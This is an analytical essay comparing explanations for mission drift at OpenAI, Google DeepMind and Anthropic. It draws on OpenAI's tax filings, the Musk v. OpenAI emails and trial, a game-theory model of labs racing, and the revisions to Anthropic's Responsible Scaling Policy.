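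The mission-drift account attributes the drift to financial pressure, and the evidence for that pressure is solid. OpenAI's net loss in 2024 was 134% of its revenue. Anthropic had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025. A company that spends more than it earns has to keep going back to investors, who can ask for something in return each time. Anthropic came much closer to breaking even in 2026, but Lévesque cites reporting that its first profitable quarter was unlikely to lead to lasting profits because of its infrastructure spending.

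This explanation fits Google less well, because Alphabet is very profitable and can fund DeepMind's research without raising money from outside investors. If Google's AI work still follows the market as closely as OpenAI's, the need to raise money cannot be the whole cause. Shareholders' expectations or rivalry between the labs might produce the same behaviour.

The sample is also tiny. Weiss declines to generalise from OpenAI and Anthropic because two firms are too few to separate the effect of a company's structure from the effects of its other features. Adding Google helps little, because all three hire from the same pool of researchers and sell to many of the same customers. The comparison still counts against the hope that an unusual legal form is enough by itself.

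Lévesque (2026) expects stock-market listings to weaken the mission further, but also says in *Coming Soon* that a listing gives activist shareholders new opportunities and that securities law adds requirements the public can use to hold a company to its commitments.

### The mission in OpenAI's tax filings

American charities describe their mission each year on a public tax form, and the tax authority can use that description to judge whether they still deserve their exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) extracted OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024.

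| Tax years | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit "humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; share plans and capabilities openly |
| 2018 and 2019 | Drops the sentence about working in a larger community and sharing openly |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Aims to build "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; OpenAI will itself "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
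| 2022 and 2023 | Adds "safely", so that the AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | "To ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and nothing more |

Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, counts six changes, but the nine filings contain six wordings and therefore five changes. Gioino also writes that "safely" appeared in every filing before the 2024 form, but OpenAI added that word only for 2022. The versions before 2022 mentioned "safe AI technology", so the 2024 form is the first with no reference to safety.

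Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the deletion and concluded that OpenAI was "making its profits a higher priority than the safety of its products". The timing looks bad because OpenAI filed the form in November 2025, a month after it completed its restructuring. Along with the safety language, OpenAI also removed the words about being unconstrained by financial return.

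OpenAI says that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity", and that it planned to achieve the rephrased mission mainly by trying to build safe AGI and sharing the benefits. The dates partly support this explanation. The new sentence is the mission from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, and Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) had already quoted it from the company's articles of incorporation in April 2025. So OpenAI put on the tax form a sentence it had been using for seven years, rather than inventing a mission without safety for its investors in late 2025.

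The phrase about financial return is more revealing because OpenAI kept it on the form even after taking on investors, launching a product and securing Microsoft's promise of $10 billion. Someone who looked for drift only in the filings would have seen a sudden break after most of the largest changes in the company's history had already happened.

When "safely" disappeared from the form, OpenAI's binding safety duties were growing stronger. The October 2025 agreement with California puts the mission ahead of stockholders on safety questions and lets a committee of the Foundation's board halt a release. Ebrahim acknowledges these terms but doubts that anyone can enforce them, because the mission the directors must follow no longer mentions safety. That legal worry is reasonable, because a director accused of neglecting safety could answer that releasing the model benefited humanity, which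 would be hard to disprove.

### Google's AI Principles

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI Principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google set general aims such as safety and fairness, and listed four kinds of application it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that breaches international norms, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights.

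In February 2025 Google removed the list. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said that countries were competing for leadership in AI as geopolitics grew more complex, and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. The new principles still refer to human oversight, international law and human rights, but do not ban weapons or surveillance.

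This is a clearer retreat than anything in OpenAI's tax filings. Google replaced a promise not to build weapons, which outsiders could check against a contract, with a promise of appropriate oversight, which allows almost any contract that somebody oversees. Google justified the change by citing national security, not profit, and the people who wrote that explanation may well believe it. But the change also lets Google bid for military work, so we can't tell from the explanation which motive mattered more.

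The 2018 protests at Google fit poorly with the superstakeholder argument, because many of the company's engineers are paid partly in shares, yet they opposed a contract, Maven, that would have earned it money. The seven founders of Anthropic likewise gave up positions at OpenAI, and in September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both labs of "gambling with our lives". Employees can evidently pull a lab towards its mission as well as away from it. A defender of the Harvard chapter could reply that Maven was a small contract for a very large company, so opposing it put nobody's fortune at risk.

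### Telling drift from adaptation

OpenAI would not have served its mission well by keeping to its 2015 plans regardless of what it learned. Its founders underestimated the cost of computing, and few people would call correcting that estimate drift. Becoming less open may also have been a correction. When OpenAI deleted the line about sharing its capabilities, it had already said in its Charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. But secrecy also protects a company from competitors, and OpenAI has not shown which reason was decisive.

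A change counts as adaptation rather than drift if the reason for it would still hold if nobody stood to gain financially, and if the lab gives up no more of its original protection than that reason requires. The 2019 capped-profit company does fairly well by this standard, since OpenAI needed capital and kept both a cap on profits and nonprofit control. The December 2024 proposal to end that control does badly, because OpenAI later kept the control and, by Altman's account, its largest conditional investor stayed in.

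The final settlement is harder to judge. Ebrahim compares it with the 1992 conversion of Health Net, a Californian health insurer, when regulators required 80% of the equity to go to a charitable foundation. The OpenAI Foundation received about 26%. The comparison is limited because OpenAI's investors already had contractual claims on its profits, and the Foundation's right to appoint directors also has some value. Still, the charity kept control but exchanged its right to all profits above the investors' caps for about a quarter of the shares.

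Conduct is better evidence than wording, but only when good conduct requires a sacrifice. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Anthropic passed one such test when it kept its Mythos-class models from general release until June 2026, although its staff already owned valuable equity. If superstakeholders always got their way, the delay would be hard to explain. But Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed out to McQue that the founders and the trust agreed on the delay "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack".

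Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. As long as the founders hold a majority of the votes, the takeover that Hart and Zingales feared is not a danger. But employees can now see the price of their shares every day, and Tallarita expects investors to put pressure on the company if a safety decision lowers that price.

On Anthropic's first day of trading, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe. In an interview reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), Amodei compared this to driving at 90 miles an hour, up from 60 before, in a car that could do 200. By that comparison, the promised pace is still 50% faster than the old one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently found that Anthropic was developing its systems about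 twice as quickly as a year earlier.

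## The sceptical account: the mission served recruitment and control from the start

Sceptics doubt that OpenAI drifted from its mission, because they doubt that its founders were ever firmly committed to it. They think the founders wanted to build AGI before Google, and that a public mission helped them hire people and raise money while they kept control. Nearly all the evidence concerns OpenAI, because a lawsuit by Musk made the founders' emails and Brockman's private journal public.

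### Hao's argument

The journalist Karen Hao makes the fullest case in *Empire of AI* (2025). *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that she interviewed about 260 people, 90 of them current or former OpenAI insiders, though Altman would not speak to her. She compares AI companies to European colonial empires, each of which claimed to be morally better than its rivals and therefore entitled to grow strong enough to beat them. Hao argues that AI companies similarly justify taking artists' work, personal data and cheap labour by saying that a worse company would otherwise get to AGI first. In *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, she calls AGI itself "largely rhetorical", an excuse for seeking more wealth and power.

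Hao's view of when the problem started has changed. Near the end of the book, in a passage reproduced in SuperSummary's study guide *Empire of AI*, she allows that the mission "may have begun as a sincere stroke of idealism", which is close to the drift account. But in a later interview with Big Think she said she had come to think the signs were there from the beginning. In her account, Musk and Altman disliked Google's dominance of AI and "wanted to be the ones who dominated it instead", so they dropped the nonprofit once it got in their way.

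The columnist Parmy Olson argues in *OpenAI Is Shattering Big Tech's Promises of a Better World* (2024) that a mission is useful because it attracts scientists and engineers and appeals to the press, investors and even regulators. She quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who said that Altman "gives people what they want to hear".

This account can be true even if the founders weren't lying. Hao met insiders whose voices trembled as they described AI killing their families, and she thinks some of the people who made the myth came to believe it. Her claim is mainly about what the mission did for the company. The test is whether the mission ever stopped the founders from doing something they wanted to do.

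### The founding emails, 2015 and 2016

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". In June he proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide what was good for the world whenever that was not obvious. Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of emails from the lawsuit.

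A sceptic will notice that beating Google comes first and that five people would have had enormous power. But Altman also wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". He planned to give researchers shares in startups backed by Y Combinator, the investment firm he ran, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. He was trying to avoid the incentive that the Harvard Law Review chapter later blamed for drift.

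Musk doubted the nonprofit form before OpenAI existed, telling Altman on 20 November 2015 that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. According to OpenAI's March post about the dispute (OpenAI, 2024), Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted a much larger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not give. So Musk chose the $1 billion figure at least partly for effect, which helps to explain why most of the money never arrived.

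The best-known document is an email that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led OpenAI's research, sent to Musk, Altman and Brockman on 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch. Responding to an article about a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, Sutskever argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything could help an unscrupulous developer with a lot of hardware. He therefore expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was still right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

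OpenAI cites this exchange to show that Musk knew the mission did not require it to open-source AGI. The quotation in its post ends just before the email's words about recruitment, though OpenAI also released the full text. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded instead that openness had been "mostly a recruiting tactic".

The sceptics have a good case on openness. Within a month of OpenAI's public promises about publishing and patents, its leading scientist, Sutskever, was treating openness as a phase in a private email. The certificate of incorporation allowed for this by requiring open source only "when applicable", but someone who joined because of the announcement would not have known. Still, Sutskever's reason for becoming less open later was safety, and he wrote in the same email that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built. His remark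 about recruitment applies to sharing the science and does not show that he thought of the wider mission as a recruiting device.

### The 2017 negotiations over control

By mid-2017 the founders were treating the nonprofit as temporary. Training an AI to play the video game Dota 2 had convinced them that they needed far more computing power. On 21 July Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should be a nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit company making AI and hardware from 2018, and later a government project. OpenAI (2024) published the message in a December post. When the system beat top players at one-on-one Dota on 11 August, Musk called the win the "triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

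They spent the next six weeks arguing about who would own the new company. Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk a bare majority of the shares and taking 11% each, according to the trial report in Local News Matters. On 4 September Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk, told Brockman that Musk seemed unwilling to accept less than 50 to 60%.

On 12 September Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and the other founders would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. But adding a director would require the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so his four appointees could have kept the board at seven and held their majority indefinitely. Three days later his wealth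 manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

Brockman and Sutskever then had second thoughts. In an email of 20 September titled "Honest Thoughts", Sutskever told Musk on behalf of them both that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They also asked why Altman cared so much about being chief executive and whether AGI was really his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of financial returns two or three years away had influenced their own decisions.

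Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for their startup. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

OpenAI says the founders turned Musk down because control by one person would have gone against the mission. Musk, however, told jurors in 2026 that his majority was meant to shrink quickly and that the others wanted as many shares as possible for themselves, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

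A sceptic does not have to decide between them. All four founders were prepared to discuss a for-profit company, and they fell out over who would run it. But in the September email, two of them offered to give up equity and personal control to keep working with Musk, and objected only to Musk having the last word over AGI. Their objection also led Musk to withhold money, and the investor Reid Hoffman had to cover salaries. The mission seems to have affected what they did, although refusing Musk also left them with more power than accepting would have.

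### Brockman's journal

In August 2017, while weighing a for-profit against the nonprofit, Brockman wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" At the trial he said that a billion dollars would have made all the hard work worthwhile. He also agreed that he had invested no money in OpenAI's for-profit arm and that his stake in it was worth nearly $30 billion.

Musk's lawyers made even more use of an entry from 6 November 2017, which they read as evidence that Brockman was hiding a plan from his main donor. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they set up a "b-corp" (the founders' term for a public benefit corporation) three months later, "then it was a lie". He added that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

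OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints a longer extract and explains the context. In October, Zilis had passed on Musk's terms for continuing with the nonprofit. Brockman and Sutskever would give Musk two more board seats, promise not to leave for some time and agree not to recruit OpenAI's staff. On OpenAI's reading, Brockman was working out why they should refuse, because it would be deceptive to accept and then convert anyway. On that reading, they did not lie, because they never accepted the terms.

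That is the more natural reading of the sentence about a lie, but it does not explain another line in the same entry, in which Brockman predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". OpenAI says Musk knew that the two men preferred a for-profit, but Brockman was less sure at the time that they would have been candid with him.

The entry also records that Sutskever felt they should try to make the nonprofit work and persuade Musk to stay. They tried to raise donations for some months. Brockman ranked a public benefit corporation with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting third.

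Both sides chose their extracts to win a lawsuit. In its post, OpenAI complains of cherry-picking but leaves out the entry about a billion dollars. Musk's filing quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor", but the notes of that September 2017 call show him asking how to turn the nonprofit into a company that was essentially philanthropic. He then said that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground".

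### Tesla and Musk's departure

After the talks collapsed, Musk suggested folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, which would immediately give the lab a billion-dollar budget. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Early in February he forwarded an email proposing that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", so that Tesla's income would pay for the research, and called the proposal "exactly right".

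The others rejected the Tesla plan, and OpenAI says its team did not want to work at Tesla. Sutskever and Brockman had already warned in September, when the founders were considering buying a chip company through Tesla, that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not fit OpenAI's mission. Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February 2018 and told them to pursue their own route to raising billions. In December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0% without a dramatic change. The Tesla plan weakens Musk's credibility as a defender of the nonprofit more than it weakens the credibility of the people who rejected it.

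Brockman's reply to the January email is probably the sceptics' most useful document. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he wrote. To keep it, he said, they should try their best to remain a nonprofit, because "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity". OpenAI put nearly the same words in its Charter that year. In the reply, a founder describes nonprofit status as a way to maintain OpenAI's reputation, and a year later OpenAI set up its capped-profit company.

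But Brockman went on to say that they should put more effort into safety and avoid the "fig leaf" seen at other institutions, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He was not addressing the public. People often want a good reputation because it is useful and also want to deserve it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024. He claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to use the money for the charitable purpose he gave it for. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had broken the trust and enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. He asked the court to remove both men, reverse the 2025 restructuring, and order as much as $134 billion to be paid to OpenAI's nonprofit.

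Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025. She wrote that whether a charitable trust existed was "a toss-up" and that the founders' emails were "highly suggestive" but not enough, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she sent the case to trial. The trial opened in Oakland in late April and lasted three weeks, before nine jurors whose verdict would be only advisory.

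Musk testified that he had given OpenAI $38 million. He objected to turning a charity into a for-profit AI company, not to for-profit AI companies as such. Under questioning he agreed that making a profit creates some safety risk and that his own company, xAI, has the same problem. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified for Musk, said the huge rewards for reaching AGI first could make safety a secondary concern. Russell accepted that this would also apply to Musk if Tesla was trying to build AGI.

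Altman testified that the co-founders thought no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, attacked Altman's honesty and reminded jurors that OpenAI's board had once dismissed him. As ABC News put it, each side alleged that "it's the other guy who was trying to control it".

The jurors also heard from two legal scholars, Daniel Hemel of New York University and John Coates of Harvard. Neither saw anything wrong with the for-profit company OpenAI had formed with Microsoft. Coates said it had generated about $200 billion of value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

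Molo answered in his closing argument that a bank robber can't defend himself by pointing to the money he left behind. He added that the OpenAI Foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial, and that it mostly made grants instead of doing AI research. Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, replied that no testimony or document showed Musk attaching conditions to his gifts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Coates's figure is a good answer to the charge that the charity lost money, but it does not settle whether the charity kept its purpose, because a charity can become rich while doing something other than what its donors intended.

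On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, the jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He could recover only for harm after a cut-off date in August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm and taken Microsoft's first billion in 2019. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding at once and said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, according to Gold and Delouya in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*.

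The verdict form covered only the time limits, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) points out. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had made a binding charitable promise or broken one. Even so, OpenAI's lawyer said the finding confirmed that the suit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity".

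Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) still described the appeal as something he had vowed to do. It did report that xAI had an appeal under way, in a separate case about trade secrets.

### Mixed motives and selected papers

Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) concluded that the case had exposed "the same power struggles and profit motives" that AI's leaders used to warn about. It did, and the 2017 correspondence shows that the founders cared about money and power. But they could also have believed in the mission, just as many doctors want both to be well paid and to see their patients recover. To show that the mission was a pretence, a sceptic would need evidence that the founders dropped it in private, but in these papers they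 argue about it constantly.

They may have had tactical reasons to do so, since "AGI dictatorship" was a powerful phrase to use against a man who wanted to be in charge. The papers also come from only a few people, lawyers on both sides selected from them, and OpenAI redacted parts of some emails it published. A journal is especially hard to interpret because people use journals to record temptations they may later resist.

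The documents do show, more narrowly, that by January 2016 Sutskever already expected openness to end, and that by the summer of 2017 the founders no longer regarded the nonprofit form as essential. OpenAI's launch announcement had emphasized both openness and the nonprofit form. This matters for the drift account because it means the founders were ready to give up the first of the safeguards in Andhov and Murray's history before they took any investor's money.

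### DeepMind and Anthropic

Hao treats every large AI company as its own empire, but her account fits DeepMind poorly. She told Hendrix that DeepMind described AGI as its purpose without turning the pursuit into a race or assuming it needed enormous scale. In her view, OpenAI started the race by presenting itself as "an anti-DeepMind". DeepMind also had less of a public promise to exploit, since in 2014 it offered on its home page only to "Solve Intelligence".

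OpenAI's founders suspected DeepMind of wanting control, and the "Honest Thoughts" email mentions a shared fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. But they were DeepMind's rivals, and Axios' *The death of AI idealism* describes Hassabis as more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries. The contract Hodson reports, which put any future AGI under an ethics board, fits both interpretations, because a founder who cared about the mission would want it, and so would one who simply wanted to keep the technology out of Google's hands.

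Anthropic fits the pattern better in some ways. Its founders presented it as the safer alternative to OpenAI, much as OpenAI had presented itself as the alternative to Google. Amodei openly says responsible practices help the company recruit, and the founders hold 50.1% of the shareholder vote, according to the Los Angeles Times. But they set up a company from the start, so they had no nonprofit promise to abandon.

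Anthropic has also publicly lost a government customer over a principle. Axios reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the company because it wanted to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rivals then accepted the "all lawful use" terms that Anthropic had rejected. A sceptic could reply that the refusal was good publicity and helped with hiring, which may be true. But if losing a government customer counts as marketing, it is hard to think of any sacrifice that would be evidence against the sceptical account.

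## The competition account: no lab can keep costly promises alone

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost it as a customer, and rivals then accepted those terms. On the competition account, this is what usually happens when one lab makes a costly promise alone. Even if its founders are sincere and its investors patient, the lab loses ground to rivals that have not made the same promise, the danger it hoped to prevent arrives anyway, and it eventually drops the promise.

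### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI planned for this problem in its 2018 Charter. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it instead. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

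The idea is sensible, because labs that work together have no reason to cut corners to beat each other. But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival shared its values, cared enough about safety and was close enough to AGI, and it is free of the promise if it decides the rival falls short on any one of these. The promise also applies just when it would be hardest to keep. With AGI perhaps two years away, OpenAI would have to tell investors who had paid for uncapped shares that it was now working for a competitor.

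In April 2026, Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was arguably in the lead. OpenAI kept competing. It could answer that Anthropic was not far enough ahead, or that nobody yet had even odds of building AGI within two years. OpenAI's Charter has no procedure for settling such a disagreement.

### Two labs and a delay

An example with invented numbers shows why a lab might go ahead even if it would rather everyone waited. Suppose labs A and B each have a model that would be safer after a delay, and together they can earn 10 units of business. If both wait or both go ahead, they split the business equally. If only one waits, it gets 2 units and the other gets 8. Each lab that goes ahead also creates a risk of a serious accident, and each such risk costs both labs 2 units apiece.

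| | B waits | B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| A goes on | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B goes on, A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by going on. If B waits, A gets 5 by waiting and 6 by going on. So A goes on whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 1 each, when they would have had 5 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

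In both cases, going on brings A 3 more units of business and adds 2 units of risk. A would wait if it put the added risk above 3 units. It would also wait if a government fined it more than 1 unit for going on, or if its lead were so long, or the delay so short, that waiting lost it only 1 unit of business. An agreement could also help, because the labs would then be choosing between 5 units each if both wait and 1 each if both go on. But each would still gain by cheating, so each has to be able to check on the other.

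Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, does not think the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. In his view, some companies close behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. Suppose lab B ignores the risk of an accident. It gets 5 whether both labs wait or both go on, so it gains nothing from an agreement to wait, and only a penalty of more than 3 units would make it wait.

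Anthropic also argues that a careful lab needs frontier models to study, which gives it another reason to continue. If the careful lab waits, the careless one leads development and an accident becomes more likely. A's result from waiting alone would then fall below 0. The argument also makes continuing look like a duty, if A is in fact more careful than B.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2025

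Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) around conditional promises. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. In September 2023 it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, because it did not yet know what more capable models would need. The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models improve faster than its safeguards, according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

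Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had expected the policy to put pressure on its own staff to have safeguards ready in time, and other companies to adopt similar policies. It thought some later safeguards, such as stopping governments from misusing its models, would probably be too hard for one company to achieve alone. It hoped that by then the world would see the danger and governments would help. In terms of the table, Anthropic was counting on somebody to change the payoffs before the promise became hard to keep.

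The first version of the RSP already contained an exception for what rivals might do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how that exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

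In version 2.0, published in October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to its promise to pause so that it covered ordinary competitors. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It reasoned that its models would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

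Anthropic loosened other requirements. In version 2.0 it stopped specifying its tests in advance and allowed itself six months between full rounds of testing, up from three. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders.

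That same month, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, mainly filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It could no longer argue convincingly that its models posed little risk in this area, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the RSP, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. Anthropic says it introduced these ASL-3 safeguards alone and that the burden was reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. The ASL-3 safeguards therefore count against the strongest form of the competition account, since a lab can evidently keep a moderately demanding promise without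 waiting for everyone else.

### Version 3.0 and what replaced the pause

The next promises would have been far harder to keep. RAND, an American research institute, has defined security levels for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It calls the highest level, meant to stop the most capable government hackers, "currently not possible". Karnofsky thought that within about two years Anthropic might well have models that the RSP would require it to protect against government attackers. He saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much.

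Anthropic was also getting close to a threshold for automated AI research. On 10 February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic, 2026). If a model crossed the threshold, the company would have to make a written case that it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 24 February it published version 3.0, which dropped that threshold and left only a much higher one, for a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

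In version 3.0 Anthropic also dropped the pause commitment. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Security against theft by governments, which it had earlier planned to require of itself, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic writes of its recommendations as a whole that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

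Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic can revise them and grades its own progress. One goal was to build a system better at finding ways around its biological-weapons filters than all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October, almost three months early.

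Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each covers its public models and the riskiest of those it uses only internally, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. If a report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. Outside review is required only if a model passes the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

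In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations that depend on rivals. Both promises apply only to models beyond the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good. Anthropic will also try to copy a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but it does not promise to delay a model for this.

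According to the table, waiting is easiest in these two situations, when a lab has a long lead or when its rivals are also waiting, but they may not arise often. Amodei told readers in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. With a lead that short, Anthropic could hardly be sure that nobody else would soon catch up. It would also need to know a good deal about its rivals' unreleased models and safeguards, which they have reasons to keep secret.

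Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, of 8 July, requires the company to disclose when it has removed material from a public Risk Report. But the company now has to share the full reports with at least 200 employees, whereas before it shared them with all staff with regular clearance.

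In the same version, Anthropic specified that the automated-research threshold applies only if AI progress accelerates, not if AI tools merely offset a slowdown elsewhere and keep progress at its old rate. METR believes that AI accounts for much of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of development. Anthropic's definition covers AI capabilities as a whole and uses progress before AI contributed much as its baseline, so a doubling that sounds close to the threshold may not meet it.

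### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that pausing alone would leave careless rivals to set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that "we didn't really feel" unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blames a political climate that favours competitiveness over regulation, and test results too unclear to persuade anyone else to act. But it concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

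Karnofsky puts less weight on competition. He says Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly to fix flaws in its design. Under the old rules, Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have forced a pause. He also thinks a company should avoid binding itself when it knows too little to choose its promises well. He expects that if Anthropic paused alone in the current political climate, it would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and hire staff. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can define them in advance.

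Zvi agrees that admitting the change early was better than quietly breaking the policy later, but says Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. His strongest evidence is that version 3.0 allows Anthropic to be the first to pass a danger threshold. The exception in version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if a rival had passed the threshold or was about to.

The other evidence is what employees told people at the time. In 2023 a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic plainly hadn't read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs a forum popular with AI safety researchers, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since said he was describing where the limits were, not promising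 that Anthropic would never move them.

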